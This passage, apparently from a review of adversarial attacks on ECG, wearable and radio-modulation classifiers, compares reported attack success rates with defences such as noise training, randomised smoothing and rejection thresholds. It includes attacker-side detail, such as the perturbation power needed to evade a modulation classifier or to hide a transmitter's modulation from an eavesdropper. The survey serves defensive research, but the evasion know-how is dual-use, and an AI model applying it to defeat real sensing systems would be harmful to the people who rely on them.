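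In simulation, the two perturbations succeeded on 65.4% and 56.2% of beats. In the hardware test, they produced only about 5 and 3 extra false detections per 40 attempts (roughly 12% and 8%). Even without an attack, the network falsely detected about 12 premature beats in each two-minute trial, so the attack was hard to distinguish from the network's ordinary errors. The perturbations were easy to see, with peaks at 19% and 40% of the height of a heartbeat, and Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist looking at the recording would be suspicious.

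Much of the gap between simulation and hardware came from the equipment, which added its own noise and stretched each perturbation to fit the average beat of the previous five seconds, although real beats vary in length. Better equipment might narrow the gap, but the experiment shows that a success rate measured in software can greatly overstate the danger to a real device.

### Whether hand-engineered features are safer

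Sadeghi and Larsson attacked only neural networks, so their results show that a deep network is vulnerable, but not whether a feature-based classifier using cumulants would be less so. The same is true of the attacks by Flowers, Kim and Han.

Han and colleagues give a reason to expect hand-engineered features to help. Doctors judge a heart's rhythm from coarse features, such as the intervals between beats, which small perturbations barely change. In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists gave altered recordings the same labels as the originals. They based their labels on the intervals between the signal's peaks, while most of the changes were in its valleys. They thought the small changes might be instrument noise.

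But the attackers had designed those perturbations to fool a network. Someone attacking a classifier based on intervals would try to add or hide a beat instead. Ono and colleagues used an expert-designed program to find the heartbeats, and had to limit the size of their perturbations because large ones made the program detect beats that didn't exist. Such false detections would be a success for an attack on interval features, though the attack would probably also be more visible.

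In two idealised radio examples, the strength of the perturbation an attacker needs depends heavily on the feature and the classes. Suppose a classifier receives clean symbols, scales their power to 1, and sets its threshold halfway between the feature's values for two modulations. The average square of the complex symbols is 1 for BPSK and 0 for QPSK. Moving a BPSK signal to that threshold takes a perturbation with at least a quarter of the signal's power, or 6 dB below the signal. The average fourth power of the amplitude is 1.32 for 16QAM and 1.38 for 64QAM. An attacker can move a 16QAM signal to that threshold with a perturbation about 36 dB below the signal, by making the strongest symbols slightly stronger and the others slightly weaker.

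The first feature would resist all the radio attacks described above at −10 dB, and the second would fail against a perturbation far weaker than the noise. Both examples assume that the attacker knows every symbol, and a real classifier would combine several features. Still, they show that a hand-engineered feature protects only where the classes differ greatly in the quantity it measures.

Experiments outside sensing confirm that shallow models can be easy to fool. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues easily evaded malicious-PDF detectors built on support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer. In *AdversariaLib* (2016), a similar attack made a linear support vector machine classify a handwritten 3 as a 7. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014)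 reports that an attacker who doesn't know such a machine's decision rule can still reliably evade it by training a substitute on similar data.

Biggio and colleagues' method follows the slope of the classifier's score, so it doesn't work directly on a random forest, whose score changes in jumps. That doesn't make the forest secure, because an attacker could search for a perturbation in another way, or build one on a smoother model and hope that it also fools the forest.

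Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, tested how well perturbations carry over between human activity classifiers when the type of model, the person, the sensor's position on the body or the dataset changes. Attacks meant only to make the classifier wrong usually carried over well. Those meant to produce a particular wrong answer succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time.

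Attack success fell sharply as the two classifiers' training data became more different. The variation between people and sensor positions that makes activity recognition unreliable therefore also makes a system harder to attack from a distance. An attacker with data from the same people and sensors doesn't face this obstacle.

### From time to frequency

Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020), in *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, tested whether the Fourier transform, a simple expert formula, could stop an attack on one network from working on another. They trained one set of networks on raw radio samples and another on the samples' Fourier transform, using four modulations at an SNR of 18 dB. The attacker had full knowledge of the raw-sample network but none of the other, and could add a perturbation with 2% of the signal's power. The table gives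 accuracies for the convolutional networks.

| Input | No attack | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | 98.9% | 23.6% | 20.6% |
| Fourier transform | 99.2% | 76.8% | 73.5% |

The raw-sample network did no better than guessing under attack, while the network trained on transformed signals kept most of its accuracy. But the attacker had not targeted the second network, and the transform itself gives little protection. It is reversible and, apart from a constant factor, preserves the size of every perturbation, so it doesn't move any signal further from a given decision boundary. An attacker who knew about the second network could attack it the same way.

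The benefit also depended on the type of network. Under the one-step attack, the convolutional network trained on frequencies was 38 points more accurate than the one trained on raw samples, averaged over perturbation strengths. For networks with only fully connected layers, the difference was 11 points. A fully connected layer can compute a Fourier transform or undo one, so the two fully connected networks may have learned more similar features than the two convolutional ones.

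Sahay's experiment fed both inputs to deep networks, so it doesn't compare deep and shallow models either. A fair comparison would also need a separate perturbation designed for each model. Testing both models with a perturbation designed for the network would favour the feature-based classifier, because it would only show whether that attack transfers to it.

### Training on perturbed or noisy signals

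The most direct defence is adversarial training on perturbed signals. Han and colleagues object that it protects only against the attack methods used in training. Kim and colleagues avoided it because the type of attack on a receiver may not be known in advance.

This defence can also reduce accuracy under ordinary disturbances, as Ford's group found with low-contrast photographs. Anyone who proposes it for a sensor therefore needs to test the network on ordinary noise and new devices as well as on attacks.

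Kim and colleagues added ten copies of each training signal, with Gaussian noise, to the training set. When the noise was small, the network trained on this larger set was more accurate than the original at every perturbation strength they tested. They suggest that the original had too few training signals for its number of weights, so the copies helped in any case. Too much noise reduced accuracy, and the best amount depended on the perturbation strength.

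This result is encouraging because the defence did not reduce accuracy. But Kim and colleagues don't report whether they recomputed the perturbations for the retrained networks. If they reused the perturbations made for the original network, part of the improvement may have occurred only because the attack transferred poorly to the retrained ones.

They also added noise at classification time, classifying 20 noisy copies of a received signal and taking a vote, as in randomised smoothing. For one altered 64QAM signal, the system classified all 20 copies correctly. For another, it classified 14 correctly and 6 incorrectly, and abstained because the vote was too close.

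By the formula from Cohen's group, even if all 20 copies receive the same label, the guarantee at 95% confidence covers only perturbations at least 23 dB weaker than the added noise. That noise was weaker than the receiver's own noise, so the guarantee wouldn't cover any of the successful radio attacks described above. Smoothing may still defeat such attacks in practice, as it did for the first signal. Sun and colleagues' 2025 results show that guarantees against larger perturbations remain difficult to obtain even on images.

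Adding noise without retraining the classifier is a less reliable defence. Flowers and colleagues added noise to four altered signals, one per modulation. On average, noise with half the perturbation's power restored the correct classification of the BPSK signal, but not of the QPSK, 8PSK or 16QAM signals.

### Rejecting doubtful signals

A classifier can also refuse to answer when a signal looks suspicious. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024; not the group that studied bearings) built such a defence for the network that Sadeghi and Larsson attacked. They compared it only with methods from 2020 or earlier.

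In one experiment, the change that an attack caused in a network's internal values grew from layer to layer. Random noise of the same power caused a much smaller change in the last layer. This fits what Yu and colleagues found in their speech network, where layers shrank small disturbances on average but enlarged some of them. Random noise mostly falls in directions that the layers shrink, while an attacker can choose a direction that they enlarge.

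The defence passes the network's last-layer values to a support vector machine, which gives each modulation a score. If no score reaches a threshold, the system rejects the signal. Zhang and colleagues also trained the network with Gaussian noise and slightly uncertain labels to make it less overconfident.

They tested the system against an attacker who knew about the defence and designed perturbations to get past the threshold. The table shows results at an SNR of 10 dB for some of the nine modulations they list, and the average of all nine. For the defended system, a rejected signal counts as a success.

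| Modulation | Undefended, PNR −10 dB | Defended, PNR −10 dB | Undefended, PNR 0 dB | Defended, PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sideband AM | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |
| Four-level amplitude (PAM4) | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| 64QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
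| Average of nine | 42.7% | 73.8% | 6.8% | 31.9% |

The results without a defence largely confirm Sadeghi and Larsson's finding, since a perturbation as strong as the noise reduced average accuracy to 7%. The effect varied by modulation, and an attacker using a hundredth of the signal's power could hide almost all QPSK and 8PSK signals but few PAM4 signals.

The defence helped a great deal against the weaker perturbation, but against the stronger one it still failed on more than two thirds of the signals, and on nearly all of those that used phase-shift keying. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the unaltered signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. The defence did well under random jamming.

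These success rates are probably too high for two reasons. First, the attack took only one step, and a longer search might find perturbations that it missed. Ford's group found that several image defences had only made errors harder to find. Second, rejecting a signal is only a partial success. Zhang and colleagues have in mind a military transmitter hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper. An eavesdropper who rejects the signal knows that something is wrong and saves the effort of decoding, but still doesn't know the modulation.

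Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, used a hand-engineered feature to detect attacks on a deep network. This feature, a signal's peak power divided by its average power, has a characteristic distribution for each modulation. They used a statistical test to compare this distribution between groups of altered and unaltered signals.

With 200 signals in each group, the test clearly detected the attack on BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK, but gave weaker evidence of it on 16QAM (p = 0.014). With 50 signals in each group, it missed the attack on 16QAM and found a significant difference between two groups of unaltered BPSK signals, which would be a false alarm.

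Because the test needs a group of signals, it can detect an attack but can't identify which signals to reject. The perturbations in this experiment were also not constrained to preserve the ratio of peak to average power. An attacker who knew about the test could add that constraint, just as Han and colleagues required their perturbations to be smooth.
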